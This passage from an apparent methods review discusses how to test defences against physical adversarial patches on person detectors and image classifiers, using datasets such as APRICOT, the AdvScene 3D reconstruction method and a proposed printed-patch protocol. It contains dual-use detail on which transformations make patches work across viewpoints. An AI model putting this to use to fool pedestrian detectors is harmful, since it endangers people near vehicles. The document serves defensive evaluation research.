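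A per-frame rate also doesn't show when the misses happen. Suppose a person walks towards a camera from 10 metres away to 2 metres in eight seconds, and the detector misses them in 120 of the 240 frames. If it misses every other frame, a system that tracks people would notice this person almost at once. If it misses the first four seconds, it doesn't notice them until they are 6 metres away, and a car would have lost four metres of stopping distance. The per-frame ASR is 50% in both cases. For a moving camera, it is better to score the whole approach, and count it as a success for the attacker if the detector hasn't found the person in several consecutive frames by a set distance.

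### Photographs and videos made for other models

Researchers can avoid printing by reusing images of patterns others have printed. For APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues had different photographers take the development and test images, so a defence can't benefit from one photographer's habits. But the patches are fixed, so they can't be adapted to a later model.

Volunteers also photograph some conditions much more often than others. In 333 of the 344 photographs of patches made for Faster R-CNN, the patch covers less than 10% of the image. The patch produced the intended object in 15% of those photographs and in all 11 of the others. The attack is most dangerous in those 11 photographs, but they are too few to compare two defences. A test should therefore assign distances and angles instead of leaving them to the photographer.

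*ImageNet-Patch* is a similar ready-made set for classifiers. Pintor and colleagues optimised its ten patches on three older networks and pasted each patch into 5,000 images. They describe the set as a quick, approximate first check and say that attacking the model itself is more accurate. The images are all digital, though anyone could print the patches.

Replayed videos of adversarial clothes have the same weakness as APRICOT, and old attacks can be weaker than they look. Liang and colleagues included photographs of people in adversarial T-shirts among their test images. The shirts had no effect on the eleven models, which had no special defences and each found at least 95% of the people. On the same photographs, a new digital patch made for the detector YOLO11s hid every person that YOLO11s had found when a grey patch was used instead. The difference is large, although the test included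 only 41 of these photographs.

### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

AdvScene, the framework by Yuan and Zhang, offers a way to move the camera around a patch without printing a new one for every test. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a large collection of soft-edged coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, shape, colour and opacity, and a program can draw the collection from any viewpoint. The procedure has four steps:

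1. The experimenters photograph a real place from many angles without a patch, and the program fits the blobs to the photographs.
2. They choose one view, the "anchor", and optimise a patch for it with an existing attack.
3. The program puts the patch into the 3D scene. It recolours blobs that already lie on the object's surface and adds new ones on a plane fitted to that surface. It adjusts them until the anchor view matches the attacked image inside the patch and the clean scene everywhere else. Other views penalise colour that leaks past the patch's edges or floats off the surface.
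4. The program draws the scene from many camera positions, and the experimenters run the model on each image.

The result is a map of where the attack works, which Yuan and Zhang call the operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens, $\Theta$ is the range of conditions tested, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds under those conditions.

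To check the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including three traffic signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. They estimated the camera position for each photograph and rendered the scene from there. For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it in. The table gives the attack success rates for some of their groups.

| Distance | Angle | Printed | Pasted | AdvScene |
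|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

AdvScene's clearest gain over pasting is at close range and steep angles, where the printed patch almost never worked but the pasted one seemed to work most of the time. However, its overall agreement of 99.30% overstates its accuracy, because the figure compares two averages and errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the eight groups in the full comparison are weighted equally, average agreement is about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for pasting. The measure also compares success rates rather than individual images, so renderings could succeed and fail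 on the wrong images and still score 100%.

AdvScene greatly overstates the attack at 3 metres and beyond, the distances that matter most for finding pedestrians. Yuan and Zhang think this is because the object covers fewer pixels, so small errors in the reconstruction matter more. Overstating the attack is safer for a defender than understating it, as pasting did at the same distances.

They then rendered 2,457 views in each of 87 scenes, 59 of single objects and 28 of roads with traffic signs. Patches that worked from the anchor view often failed once the camera moved sideways, closer or further away, but rotating the camera about its line of sight mattered little. The range of views where patches worked differed between the two detectors tested, and on roads it was lopsided because a car passes a sign on one side. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at steep angles.

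Yuan and Zhang found that a patch made without EOT worked almost nowhere beyond the anchor view. Random changes of position, size, rotation and perspective greatly widened the range of views where it worked, while random blur, noise and compression alone did almost nothing. A printed test whose attacker left out the geometric changes would therefore probably be too easy to pass. The non-printability score made little difference, but this finding is weaker because the patch was rendered in the file's original colours and never printed.

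AdvScene can't yet replace printed tests of a patch-trained model. Yuan and Zhang checked it against real photographs with only one undefended classifier, and they tested no adversarially trained model. It handles only flat patches on rigid objects in mostly still scenes, so it can't test patches on clothes. An experimenter could optimise a patch on a defended model and place it in a reconstructed scene, but would first need to run a smaller printed test on that model. AdvScene is already suitable for choosing the distances and angles at which to film printed patches.

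The October 2026 framework by Liang and colleagues is further from a physical test than its title suggests. They optimise a separate patch for each of eleven models, with random rotation and brightness, and paste it onto the centre of each person. They state that "physical" refers to the kind of attacker they have in mind, and they list the lack of printed patches and camera footage among their limitations. Their grey-patch control and sorting of failures would also work in a printed test.

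### A protocol for each kind of model

The designs below are small enough for one research group to run. Each has nine conditions: six adversarial prints, a grey print, a scrambled print and no print.

| | Patch-trained person detector | Patch-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Defended detector and its undefended version | Defended classifier and its undefended version |
| Adversarial prints | Three made for each model | Three made for each model, at least one aimed at a label absent from the defensive training |
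| Subjects | 6 wearers of different heights | 20 objects from different categories |
| Scenes | 2 indoors, 2 outdoors | 10 objects indoors, 10 outdoors |
| Positions | 3, 6 and 9 metres, each at 0, 30 and 60 degrees | Patch covering 10% and 25% of the image, each at 0, 30 and 60 degrees |
| Photographs per condition | 6 × 4 × 9 = 216 | 20 × 6 = 120 |
| Photographs in all | 1,944 | 1,080 |
| Main result | Share of people missed, with the grey print as control | Share of wrong labels, and share with the attacker's label |

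If a defence is meant to work against clothing, the test should use outfits instead of flat prints. To test the detector, each wearer should walk towards the camera once in every scene and condition, which gives 24 approaches per condition. Even if the detector finds the wearer in time in all 24, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%.

The statistics should count each session (one wearer in one scene) or each object as one sample, not each photograph. If the miss rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 20 points, 24 sessions give an interval of about 8 points either way, or somewhat more because the same six people appear in every scene. Twenty objects with a standard deviation of 30 points give about 14 points either way. These intervals are narrow enough to confirm a gain as large as Vax-a-Net's, from 7% to 56% correct, but too wide to separate two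 defences that differ by 5 points.

Experimenters should fix the thresholds and the rules for success before filming. They should also report results for all three prints made for each model, because picking the most damaging one afterwards exaggerates the attack. Someone who wants a worst case can choose the strongest print in a short pilot session and measure it on new footage. If the undefended model does no worse with the prints made for it than with the scrambled one, the experimenters have to make new prints.
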